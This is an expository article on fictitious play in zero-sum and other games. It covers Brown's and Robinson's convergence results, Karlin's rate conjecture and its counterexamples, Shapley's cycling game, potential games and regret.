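In the weighted game, where rock wins 2 from scissors, the even split produced by naive self-play had an exploitability of 2/3 after every cycle. Under fictitious play with the same tie-breaking rule, the players choose rock for 1 round, paper for 4 and scissors for 3 in the first cycle. In the next cycle, they choose rock for 5 rounds, paper for 12 and scissors for 7.

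| After round | Rock, paper, scissors | Average strategy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 4, 3 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 6, 16, 10 | 0.188, 0.5, 0.313 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 28, 64, 36 | 0.219, 0.5, 0.281 | 0.125 |
| 800 | 190, 400, 210 | 0.238, 0.5, 0.263 | 0.05 |

The averages approach the equilibrium of 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors. The larger prize when rock beats scissors changes how long each run lasts. Every round of rock takes 2 points off the score for scissors, while every round of paper adds back only 1. The players therefore keep playing paper for longer before the score for scissors catches up, and paper takes up exactly half of every cycle.

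Fictitious play also reaches the fourth action from the earlier example, which beats rock, paper and scissors but wins only 0.1 each time. Naive self-play never led to this action, but here its score against the opponent's record rises by 0.1 in every round that the opponent uses one of the other three. After 41 rounds the fourth action has a score of 4.1 and the best of the other three has 4, so both players switch to the fourth action in round 42. From then on its score stays at 4.1 and the others fall, so both players keep using it. Their exploitability at round $n$ is then $8.2/n$, which reaches 0.01 at round 820.

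### Why the average improves: the continuous version

*Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949) describes differential equations in which the players adjust continuously instead of in rounds. The steady states of these equations solve the game, and the paper also describes step-by-step versions for digital computers. The continuous version has a short proof of convergence.

Let $p$ and $q$ be the two average strategies, let $b$ be the row player's best response to $q$, and let $c$ be the column player's best response to $p$. Each average moves towards the latest reply:

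$$\frac{dp}{ds} = b - p, \qquad \frac{dq}{ds} = c - q.$$

The variable $s$ measures time, and it advances less with each round. In the discrete procedure, round $n$ moves the average by a fraction $1/n$, so it corresponds to $1/n$ of a unit of $s$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots + 1/n$ grows like the natural logarithm of $n$, so $s$ is roughly $\log n$ after $n$ rounds.

Exploitability is what $b$ earns against $q$ minus what $p$ earns against $c$, or $E = bAq - pAc$. While the two replies stay the same, only $q$ changes in the first term and only $p$ in the second, which gives

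$$\frac{d}{ds}(bAq) = bA(c - q) = bAc - bAq,$$

$$\frac{d}{ds}(pAc) = (b - p)Ac = bAc - pAc.$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes $bAc$ and leaves

$$\frac{dE}{ds} = -(bAq - pAc) = -E.$$

A player switches replies only when the old and new replies earn the same, so $E$ doesn't jump at a switch, and the equation holds again right after it. Exploitability therefore shrinks as $e^{-s}$. Since $s$ is the logarithm of the number of rounds $n$, this is the $1/n$ rate Brown conjectured.

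The proof depends on the game being zero-sum. The row player's new reply $b$ improves the row player's average but reduces what the column player could have gained, and the column player's new reply $c$ does the same in reverse. The payoff from playing $b$ against $c$, $bAc$, appears in both lines because one matrix describes both players' payoffs. With two different matrices the terms generally don't cancel, and fictitious play can fail to converge outside zero-sum games.

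### What whole rounds add

The same bookkeeping shows what goes wrong when the players choose simultaneously in each round. Let $D_n = \max_i R_n(i) - \min_j C_n(j)$ be the gap between the two players' best scores, so that exploitability is $D_n/n$. If the players choose $i$ and $j$, the round adds $A_{ij}$ to both the row player's score for $i$ and the column player's score for $j$. As long as both actions still have the best scores afterwards, these additions cancel, $D_n$ stays the same, and exploitability again falls as $1/n$.

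But an action can lose its lead during the round in which a player uses it, and the gap then grows by the new leader's margin. After round 15 of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, rock and paper are tied at 2 points. Under the tie-breaking rule the players choose rock once more, which raises paper to 3 points and the gap from 4 to 6. In the continuous version, the players would have switched as soon as the two tied, before paper could get ahead.

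The gap never shrinks, so these late switches add up. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two out of every three switches raise the top score by 1, and there are about $\sqrt n$ switches in $n$ rounds. The top score is therefore about $\tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt n$, and exploitability is about $4/(3\sqrt n)$ instead of a constant divided by $n$. Wang describes the path as triangles that spiral outward. The naive learner in the disc game also spiralled outward, but here the players divide by $n$, which grows faster than the spiral.

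If a late switch happened in every round, the gap could grow in proportion to $n$, which would keep exploitability from ever reaching zero. The continuous argument can't rule this out, because the continuous version has no late switches. Wang recounts that Christopher Harris did use the continuous version in 1998 to give another proof that the discrete version converges, but that proof doesn't limit how many rounds convergence takes.

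### Robinson's proof

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that the bounds converge to the value of the game. The proof works for simultaneous and alternating moves, and for any tie-breaking rule. According to a footnote, the theorem also answers a question from a series of mathematical problems at RAND.

Robinson divides the history of play into stretches of $T$ rounds and calls an action eligible in a stretch if it has the best score at some point in that stretch. She treats separately the stretches where every action of both players is eligible and those where at least one action is not.

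If every action is eligible, the scores must be close together. Let $a$ be the largest absolute payoff. Each score changes by at most $aT$ during the stretch and equals the best score at some point, so a player's highest and lowest scores differ by at most $2aT$ at the end. The two players' scores also have the same weighted average, which is $n$ times the payoff when the two average strategies are played against each other. The gap $D_n$ is therefore at most $4aT$, however many rounds came before.

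If some action is never eligible, nobody uses it during the stretch, so for those $T$ rounds the players are playing a smaller game without it. Robinson can then use induction, assuming that the theorem holds for all smaller games and showing that it must hold for this one too. For any small number $\varepsilon$, she picks $T$ large enough that the gap in every smaller game is below $\varepsilon T/2$ after $T$ rounds. The gap in the full game then grows by less than $\varepsilon T/2$ over the stretch. Because the stretch starts in the middle of play, the players bring scores from earlier rounds into the smaller game. Robinson therefore had to prove a more general theorem than Brown had asked for, one that also covers players who start with nonzero scores.

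At the end of the last stretch in which every action was eligible, the gap was at most $4aT$. Each stretch since then has added less than $\varepsilon T/2$, so the gap is now less than $4aT + \varepsilon n/2$, which is at most $\varepsilon n$ once $n$ reaches $8aT/\varepsilon$. If every action was never eligible in the same stretch, the gap is smaller still. Exploitability therefore ends up below any positive $\varepsilon$. The induction starts from a game with one action per player, where the gap is always zero.

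The proof guarantees convergence but is a poor guide to how long it takes in practice. Each extra action multiplies the number of rounds the proof requires by at least $8a/\varepsilon$, because $T$ comes from the same argument for a smaller game. For ordinary rock-paper-scissors and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factors are 80, 160, 320 and 640, so the proof guarantees exploitability below 0.1 only after about 2.6 billion rounds. In the simultaneous run above, exploitability stays below 0.1 from round 201 onwards. Mathematicians spent the following decades working out how slow fictitious play can be.

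## 1959 to 2026: how fast the average becomes hard to exploit

Robinson's proof removes one action at a time, and each removal multiplies the number of rounds needed by a factor proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, $m+n-2$ must be removed before each player has only one left. The proof therefore guarantees exploitability below $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds that grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{m+n-2}$. Equivalently, exploitability after $t$ rounds is at most $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ times a constant that depends on the game.

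The exponent is 1/4 for rock-paper-scissors. For a game with ten actions per player it is 1/18, too small for the bound to be useful in practice. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is $t^{-1/2}$ in every zero-sum game, however many actions it has.

| Exploitability falls as | Rounds for a tenfold cut | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1}$ | 10 times as many | 100 times |
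| $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| $t^{-1/18}$ | $10^{18}$ times | $10^{36}$ times |

Both runs of rock-paper-scissors in the last section fit Karlin's rate. In the weighted game, exploitability halved each time the number of rounds quadrupled. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), list other reasons to believe the conjecture. The continuous version of fictitious play converges faster, at $1/t$, and a close relative that adds random noise to the scores before choosing reaches $t^{-1/2}$. This relative is a no-regret algorithm, which means that in the long run it earns almost as much per round as the best single action would have, whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm, because an opponent who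 predicts its moves can beat it every time, so the standard theory of no-regret algorithms doesn't settle how fast fictitious play converges.

### Where the square root comes from

In rock-paper-scissors, the runs get longer as the gap $D_t$ between the two players' best scores grows. Only about $\sqrt t$ switches therefore fit in $t$ rounds, so the gap grows in proportion to $\sqrt t$, and exploitability, which is $D_t/t$, falls in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$. Each switch adds at most a constant to the gap, so exploitability falls at least this fast in any game where the length of each run is at least proportional to the gap.

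A slower game needs short runs even when the gap is already large, so that late switches keep adding to it. All the counterexamples below do this by repeatedly sending the players back to an early stage of some smaller game.

Players can reach low exploitability without finding the equilibrium actions. Daskalakis and Pan cite a proof that players may take exponentially many rounds, relative to the length of the game's description, before they use any equilibrium action. In the earlier example with a fourth action, the players adopted that action in round 42 when it won 0.1 from each of the others. If it won only 0.01, they would need about 4,400 rounds, and each further decimal place would multiply the wait by about 100. Meanwhile, their exploitability would keep falling at Karlin's rate.

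### Slowing play down with ties

Daskalakis and Pan disproved Karlin's conjecture with a matching game. Each player chooses one of $n$ actions, and the row player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. The payoff matrix is therefore the identity matrix, and in equilibrium both players use every action equally often. Under fictitious play, the row player chooses the column player's most frequent action so far, and the column player chooses the row player's least frequent one. Ties are common because the players compare actions by counts of past plays. The conjecture allowed ties to be broken in any way, so Daskalakis and Pan broke them in ways that slowed convergence.

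With two actions, this gives $t^{-1/2}$. With three actions, suppose the row player has used every action equally often, while the column player has used the third action most often. Let $G$ be the current gap, which here is the column player's highest count minus the row player's lowest.

The row player now repeats the third action. The column player can choose freely between the other two, and uses them until all three of its counts are equal. This takes $3G$ rounds and leaves the gap unchanged. The row player has now used the third action $3G$ more times than either of the others, so the column player avoids that action. The row player faces a three-way tie, so it can avoid the third action too. For the next $6G$ rounds, both players use only the first two actions, as if they had just started a two-action game. By then the row player's counts are level again, and the pattern can repeat.

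A new two-action game raises the gap by an amount proportional to $\sqrt G$ in $6G$ rounds, whereas one whose gap had already reached $G$ would raise it by only about a constant in the same time. A gap that grows by about $\sqrt G$ every $9G$ rounds is proportional to $t^{2/3}$, so exploitability falls as $t^{-1/3}$. The three-action game can then serve as the inner game of a four-action one, and repeating this gives a rate of $t^{-1/n}$ for $n$ actions. Daskalakis and Pan had to add padding rounds to each inner game so that it ends exactly when the row player's counts are equal.

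With ten actions, cutting exploitability tenfold now takes $10^{10}$ times as many rounds. But the result depends on breaking ties in different ways at different times. Daskalakis and Pan therefore gave the name "Karlin's strong conjecture" to the version they had disproved, and left open a weak conjecture, in which players break ties at random or by a fixed order of preference. When they simulated random tie-breaking on their own games and on games with random payoffs, exploitability still appeared to fall as $t^{-1/2}$.

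### What a consistent rule restores

Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, objected that the slow run is technically fictitious play but "by no means natural". They proved that breaking ties in a fixed order restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate for any diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, including the identity matrix. Their bound doesn't get worse as the number of actions grows. They also proved that, under such a rule, play on the identity matrix can't converge faster than this if both players start with a single action.

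With a fixed order, play alternates between two phases. In the first, both players use the same action until the column player switches to another to avoid being matched. In the second, the row player keeps the old action until the new one has caught up in the column player's record, then switches too. Each pair of phases adds at most a constant to the gap and lasts for a time at least proportional to the gap, so the square-root argument applies. This was the first improvement on Robinson's rate for any class of games with three or more actions per player. The authors thought the weak conjecture was likely true.

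*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) added a second class of games, in which the actions form a ring. Each action beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with any others. The stakes can be any positive numbers, so the class includes weighted rock-paper-scissors. If both players start the same way and always break ties alike, exploitability falls at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$ under any tie-breaking rule, even an adversarial one. Once the gap has started to grow, the current action can tie only with the next one in the ring, so a bad rule can delay a switch but can't change the order in which players go round.

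Tie-breaking can still make exploitability fall faster. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that one tie-breaking rule keeps the gap bounded when all the stakes are equal. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, players only need to switch as soon as the next action's score ties the current one's. The best score then never rises above 1, and exploitability is exactly $2/t$. At round 900 this is 0.002, compared with 0.044 under the rule that prefers rock to paper and paper to scissors.

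The same paper proves a $t^{-1/2}$ rate in these games for gradient descent with large steps, from almost any shared starting point. Large steps soon push the learner all the way to a single action, after which it circles the ring much as fictitious play does.

### Slow play without ties

Wang disproved the weak conjecture in 2025 by building a game with ten actions per player in which exploitability falls only as $t^{-1/3}$, although no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the actions form three games of rock-paper-scissors. The tenth is used once, to give the others suitable starting scores.

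While the players are using block A, every round raises the scores in block B and lowers those in block C. When block B catches up, play moves there, then to block C, and then back to block A. Wang used a computer search to find payoffs between the blocks that also undo each block's progress while the players are using the other two. When play returns to a block, its three scores are where they were, relative to each other, at an earlier stage of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, when runs were shorter and the best score rose faster.

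The $k$th turn lasts about $108k^2$ rounds and raises the best score by about $4k$. After $k$ turns, the players have played about $36k^3$ rounds and the best score is about $2k^2$. Exploitability is twice the best score divided by the number of rounds $t$, or about $1/(9k)$, which is proportional to $t^{-1/3}$.

The difference from Karlin's rate is modest at first. Under Wang's formulas, exploitability falls to 0.01 after roughly 110,000 rounds, compared with 18,000 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Reaching 0.001 takes about 54 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million.

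### Slower than any fixed power

In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that exploitability can fall more slowly than $t^{-1/3}$. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, they built a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions per player in which exploitability falls as $t^{-1/k}$. Both players start with a prescribed action, and every best response after that is unique.

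| $k$ | Actions per player | Rate | Rounds for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |
| 8 | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ | 100 million times |

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly puts the current game inside a larger one. In the starting game, phase $q$ consists of one run of each action, with lengths $3q+5$, $3q+6$ and $3q+7$. Each phase raises the best score by 1, but later phases take longer.

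Leaving aside a scaling factor, players in the larger game go through phases $q$ to $2q-1$ and then return to phase $q+1$ instead of going on to phase $2q$. The best score keeps its gains, and only the differences between the scores go back. Each of these longer stages raises the best score by about $q$ and takes a number of rounds proportional to $q^2$. After $q$ stages, the best score is proportional to $q^2$ and the number of rounds to $q^3$, so exploitability is proportional to $1/q$, or $t^{-1/3}$. Applying the same step to this new game makes the best score proportional to $q^3$ and the number of rounds to $q^4$, so exploitability is proportional to $t^{-1/4}$.

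The payoffs have to produce all this without changing during play. One new action marks the end of each stage. Its payoffs are the same as those of the action that leads at the start of each phase, except for a correction that depends on how much of the stage remains. Its score stays just below the best score until the stage ends, then moves ahead.

Playing this action once brings in two groups of reset actions. The first group lowers all the old scores, which keeps the old actions out of use. The second raises them again to the pattern needed for the next stage. This is difficult to arrange because, in a zero-sum game, the same payoffs determine both how the reset actions change the old scores and how the old actions change the reset scores. A single fixed matrix has to satisfy both sets of conditions for infinitely many stages.

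Going from $k$ to $k+1$ adds $2k+3$ actions. The total grows only with the square of $k$ because each game contains a single copy of the previous one. Repeating a construction that needs several copies, as Wang's does, would make the number of actions grow exponentially. The paper also gives a game with a rate of $t^{-1/3}$ that has seven actions, three fewer than Wang's.

They developed the games and proofs with ChatGPT and Gemini and verified the main construction in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The result shows that no single exponent works for all zero-sum games, even when ties play no part.

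The range of possible rates for a game of a given size is still wide. With 76 actions per player, the new game has an exponent of 1/8, while Robinson's proof guarantees only 1/150. With $n$ actions per player, the exponents in the new family shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, and Robinson's shrink like $1/n$. The authors ask whether some games come close to Robinson's bound under a fixed tie-breaking rule, as the identity matrix does when ties are broken adversarially.

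They also ask which structural features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. Diagonal games and rings have it under the conditions above, but nobody has a general description of the games that do. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) note in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that the conjecture is still open for games with random payoffs. Simulations of such games suggest a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, so the slow games may be rare, but this has not been proved.

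### Changing the reply or the step size

Ordinary fictitious play is slow because it repeats each action for longer and longer. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022) shorten these runs in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*. In each round, both players first work out the reply that ordinary fictitious play would choose. Each player then temporarily adds the opponent's expected reply to the opponent's record and chooses a best response to the updated average. Only this second choice enters the permanent record.

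In rock-paper-scissors, with the usual tie-breaking rule and a first move of rock, the players choose rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors and rock. After these six rounds they have used each action twice, so exploitability is zero. They then repeat paper, scissors and rock, returning to equal shares every three rounds. In between, the best score never exceeds 1, so exploitability is at most $2/t$.

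Cloud and colleagues proved that the anticipatory version converges at a $1/t$ rate on unweighted rings of three or four actions, whatever the tie-breaking rule. They proved the same rate for a kind of ladder of any length, in which each action is the best response to the one below it. Ordinary fictitious play climbs this ladder slowly because it spends longer on each rung. For zero-sum games in general, they could prove only that the anticipatory version converges and satisfies Robinson's worst-case bound.

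Each round of the anticipatory version computes two replies, so the methods were compared after equal numbers of replies. In 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player, the anticipatory version was ahead about half the time after six replies and almost always after 130. Its advantage grew with the size of the game. With neural networks, estimated exploitability fell from 10.6 to 7.4 in a simple fighting game, but there was essentially no difference in a game about collecting rock, paper and scissors items.

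Markakis and Santorinaios keep the ordinary replies but change the step size. Their method, almost greedy fictitious play, tries different weights for the newest reply and uses the one that makes exploitability lowest, instead of using $1/t$. If both replies are still best responses after a step of size $\eta$, exploitability is multiplied by $1-\eta$. This is the discrete-round version of the equation behind the continuous proof.

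The method is only "almost" greedy because a fully greedy one can get stuck. If both players start with rock, the best step towards paper is 2/3, which leaves them with one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses. If the tie-breaking rule picks paper again, any further step increases exploitability, so the best step is zero and the strategies stop changing. In the first experiment, rounding errors happened to push the players past such ties. The method now guarantees this push by requiring every step to be at least some small number $\delta$.

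Their theorem gives a rate of $1/(\kappa t)$, down to a level of exploitability that depends on $\delta$. Here $\kappa$ measures the best response's lead over the next-best action relative to the current exploitability, and they could not bound it. The proof works only if this ratio stays away from zero, but near a tie it can be tiny while exploitability is still large, as happens at a mix of one third rock and two thirds paper. The best step often ends at such a tie, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the $1/t$ rate than the theorem.

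In those experiments, exploitability fell roughly as $n/t$ in random games with 50 and 500 actions per player. Choosing the step adds computation to each round, but the method still saved time overall. In a 50-action game, it reached an exploitability of 0.0001 in just over 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds.

### Close to equilibrium without settling

All these rates measure exploitability, which can approach zero even if the average strategy never converges, provided the game has many equilibria. Robinson's theorem implies that the average gets arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria, but not that it converges to any one of them.

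*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives an example in which the row player has two actions and the column player has three.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Second** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The column player's only equilibrium strategy is the third action, which limits the row player to 1/4. The row player can guarantee 1/4 by playing the first action between 25% and 75% of the time, so every mixture in that range is an equilibrium strategy.

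While the row player's average is inside the range, the column player chooses the third action. This adds 1/4 to both of the row player's scores, so their order doesn't change and the row player keeps playing the same action. If that is the first action, its share rises until it passes 75%. The column player then switches to the second action, which raises the row player's score for matching it. Eventually the row player switches too, and the first action's share falls to 25% before the same thing happens in reverse. The total number of rounds has to triple for an unused action's share to fall from 75% to 25%, so each swing takes about twice as long as all the play before it.

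Moon proved that no tie-breaking rule can prevent this in a class of games. In these games, neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that some other strategy always outperforms. One player's equilibrium strategies all use every action, and they fill a region with the same number of dimensions as the full set of mixtures. If that player's average starts outside the region, as it does when there is no record yet, it can never converge to a single point.

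Inside the region, the average keeps moving for the reason just described. It can't settle on the edge either, because there the column player occasionally departs from its equilibrium action, and these departures favour some of the row player's actions over others. As the departures accumulate, the least favoured action falls further behind. Eventually it would take so long to catch up that the row player couldn't keep using every action in steady proportions.

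Games with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always have a single equilibrium, so the problem doesn't arise. It is more likely in games with whole-number or other structured payoffs. Moon does not determine exactly which games and starting points cause it. In one game whose equilibria form a line inside a triangle of mixtures, some simulated runs seemed to settle near the middle of the line, while others kept drifting along it.

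A player who waits for their average strategy to stop moving may therefore wait forever, even after it has become almost impossible to exploit. Anyone who knows the payoff matrix can instead use Brown's bounds on the value of the game to decide when to stop.

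## 1964 onward: games and opponents that defeat fictitious play

Even in zero-sum games where fictitious play converges slowly, the average strategies eventually get arbitrarily close to equilibrium. Researchers once conjectured that this would happen in every game. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley gave a counterexample with only three actions per player. The convergence proofs also assume that both players use fictitious play, and an opponent who knows the rule can beat it even in a zero-sum game.

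### Shapley's game

Shapley's example can use the actions of rock-paper-scissors with different payoffs. The row player earns 1 by matching the column player's action, and the column player earns 1 by choosing the action that beats the row player's. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Paper** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
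| **Scissors** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The players compete over who earns the 1, but both want to avoid the three cells where neither earns anything. Shapley suspected that fictitious play could fail only in games with this mixture of competition and coordination. In the only equilibrium, each player uses each action a third of the time and earns 1/3 on average.

Suppose both players start with rock. The column player switches to paper to beat it, and the row player then switches to paper to match. The column player moves on to scissors, the row player follows, and the same happens with rock, which completes a loop of six steps. If players keep their current action when scores tie, the runs have these lengths:

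| Run | Row player, column player | Rounds | Share of all play so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock, rock | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | Rock, paper | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | Paper, paper | 4 | 57% |
| 4 | Paper, scissors | 7 | 50% |
| 5 | Scissors, scissors | 12 | 46% |
| 6 | Scissors, rock | 19 | 42% |
| 7 | Rock, rock | 29 | 39% |
| 8 | Rock, paper | 44 | 37% |
| 9 | Paper, paper | 66 | 36% |

From the fifth run onwards, each run is 3 rounds longer than the combined length of the runs one and three places before it. Run 10, for example, lasts 66 + 29 + 3 = 98 rounds. In that run the column player chooses scissors, and the row player keeps choosing paper until the score for scissors overtakes that of paper. Scissors has to make up the 66 points that paper gained on it in run 9, as well as the 29 points that rock gained on it in run 7, because paper had to catch up with rock before the row player would switch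 to paper.

As the runs get longer, the extra 3 becomes negligible, and each run is $\theta$ times as long as the last, where $\theta^3 = \theta^2 + 1$ and so $\theta \approx 1.466$. Each full loop therefore takes $\theta^6 \approx 9.9$ times as long as the one before.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so any single run becomes a negligible share of all play. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up about 32% of all play. When the row player switches away from an action, that action makes up about 59% of their record, and the other two make up 28% and 13%. The averages therefore keep circling the equilibrium without getting closer.

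Adding up the scores shows that the players' average play can't converge to the equilibrium. Players always use the action with their best score, so a player's best score rises each round by at least what that player earns. One of the two players earns 1 in every round of the loop, so after $n$ rounds their best scores add up to at least $n$. If average play were near the equilibrium, every action would earn about 1/3 per round against the opponent's average, and the best scores would add up to only about $2n/3$.

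In the long run, each player's average payoff in the loop stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, higher than the 1/3 they would get in equilibrium.

Shapley proved that fictitious play fails in a class of games with the same pattern of best, middle and worst payoffs. In each round of a run, the current action gains the difference between the best and worst payoffs on the action that will replace it. In each round of the next run, the replacement gains back only the difference between the best and middle payoffs, so it needs more rounds. If the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0, each run must last at least twice as long as the one before. The argument works for any tie-breaking rule and, with small changes, for alternating moves and continuous time.

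### Where the averages do converge

Researchers have since looked for classes of games in which fictitious play is certain to reach equilibrium. The main ones are:

| Class of games | Why the averages converge |
|---|---|
| Zero-sum games | The players' payoffs cancel, so the gap between their best scores grows more slowly than the number of rounds. |
| Potential games, including those in which both players receive the same payoff | Each reply raises a single shared quantity, apart from errors that shrink quickly, and this quantity has an upper limit. |
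| Generic games in which one player has only two actions | Play almost always ends at a pure equilibrium or in a four-step loop like that of matching pennies. |
| Games solvable by repeatedly removing strictly dominated actions | Players stop using the dominated actions, then any actions that become dominated without them, until one each is left. |

In a potential game, whenever a player switches strategies, a function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. "Generic" rules out certain ties. Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, require every pure strategy to have a single best response. Some such condition is necessary even when each player has only two actions. According to Moon, Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in these games under one tie-breaking rule, but in 1996 Monderer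 and Sela found a game where it fails to converge under another.

Wu and colleagues proved that the continuous version of fictitious play also converges in a class of games with three actions per player. They solve for the mixtures that would make each player indifferent between all three actions, allowing negative probabilities. The theorem applies if both players' solutions contain a negative probability. It doesn't apply to Shapley's game, where both solutions give each action a probability of one third.

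Fictitious play can still take impractically long to converge in a potential game. *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) gives a shared-payoff game in which one player has two actions and the other has three. If one payoff exceeds another by only $2^{-k}$, the players can go $2^k$ rounds before playing any equilibrium action.

Panageas, Patris and colleagues, in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, showed in 2023 that tiny payoff differences aren't necessary. This is their game with four actions per player, in which both players receive the number in the chosen cell:

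| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers from 1 to 7 spiral inwards, and the only pure equilibrium is the cell worth 7. From the bottom-left corner, naive players who reply to each other's latest action reach it in six steps. Players using fictitious play visit the same cells but stay much longer in each one. The next action earns only 1 more per round than the current action, so players switch only after these one-point gains make up the current action's whole accumulated score. If players keep their current action when scores tie, they spend 1, 2, 7, 28, 141 and 846 rounds in the first six cells and reach the seventh in round 1,026. With six actions per player, the spiral has 11 cells and the players need about 4.7 million rounds to reach the last one.

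With $n$ actions per player, the wait grows at least as fast as $4^n\,((n/2-2)!)^4$ under any tie-breaking rule. Choosing the first pair of actions at random reduces the expected wait by at most a factor of $n^2$. Unlike in the zero-sum examples, exploitability here can't become small before the players find the equilibrium actions, because any sufficiently close approximation to an equilibrium puts nearly all its weight on the final cell, as Panageas and colleagues proved.

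### Testing whether a loop is stable

Shapley's proof covers one class of games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a test for whether any proposed loop in any finite game is stable under the continuous version of fictitious play. A loop is stable if play from all nearby starting scores follows it and settles into the same proportions.

Between switches, every action's score changes at a constant rate, so each lap around a loop multiplies the list of scores by a fixed matrix. The loop is stable if the matrix has a single largest eigenvalue and players starting from the corresponding eigenvector of scores follow the loop in the right order. The scores grow by a factor of this eigenvalue on each lap, about 9.9 in Shapley's game with payoffs of 0 and 1.

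The test runs in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether a fast method exists for finding a stable loop. Biggar and Papadimitriou found that a loop is always stable if it has more than four steps and no player can leave it without a loss, except by taking the next step. Shapley's loop meets these conditions when the best, middle and worst payoffs all differ. They also proved that the same loops are stable under the replicator dynamic, the model of evolution described earlier, so the cycling isn't peculiar to fictitious play.

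In a four-step loop, by contrast, every lap takes exactly the same time in the continuous version, so each lap makes up a shrinking share of the record and the averages can settle.

### Do random starts help?

Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, tried random starting strategies as a remedy on one of Shapley's games. In this version, the player who earned 1 in the table above earns 2, the other player earns 1, and the three empty cells still give both players 0. Ganzfried ran fictitious play for 100,000 rounds from each of 100,000 random pairs of mixed strategies. In 33,403 of these runs, neither player could gain as much as 0.0001 by switching away from their final average strategies.

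A few random restarts are therefore enough to compute this game's equilibrium, but both players get 0 in every round of the successful runs. The equilibrium gives each player 1 on average, and Shapley's loop gives 1.5. Once play reaches a cell with a nonzero payoff, it follows the loop forever, so the averages can converge only if every round lands on a cell where both players get 0. In those runs, both players switch actions at the same moment, which takes them from one zero-payoff cell to the next, and they use all three actions equally often. A random start is equally likely to lead first to any of the nine cells, and three of them have zero payoffs, which explains why about a third of the runs succeeded.

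The remedy also requires play to proceed in discrete rounds. In continuous time, the sum of the two players' best-response payoffs would fall towards 0, the total they were earning. That is impossible, because a best response in this game earns at least 1 against any mixture. Ganzfried tested only this game, but suspects that others in Shapley's class behave similarly.

### An opponent who knows the rule

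In matching pennies, suppose a fictitious player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. It copies whichever side the opponent has shown more often, so an opponent who knows the rule can always show the other. If the fictitious player chooses heads in a tie, play goes as follows:

| Round | Opponent's past heads, tails | Fictitious player | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | Heads | Tails |
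| 2 | 0, 1 | Tails | Heads |
| 3 | 1, 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 4 | 1, 2 | Tails | Heads |

The fictitious player loses every round, but after any even number of rounds, both players have shown heads exactly half the time, so their average strategies are in equilibrium.

The fictitious player's expectations are also wrong in every round. Against a nearly even record, it expects roughly to break even, but it loses 1. Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997), in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, proved that in continuous fictitious play and in versions that smooth the choice of reply, the difference between the payoff a player expects next and the average of its past payoffs shrinks to zero over time.

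### Regret and follow the leader

Researchers in online learning, the study of making decisions one at a time as data arrive, know fictitious play as "follow the leader". As Panageas and colleagues note, each player picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. Researchers usually judge such a rule by its regret, which is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the player earned. In the matching pennies example, always showing heads would have broken even over $n$ rounds, for even $n$, while the fictitious player lost $n$, so its regret stays at 1 per round.

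Regret grows only when another action takes the lead, as does the gap between the best scores in a zero-sum game. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players using fictitious play change actions so rarely that each has a total regret of only 20 after 900 rounds, but the opponent in matching pennies forces the lead to change every other round.

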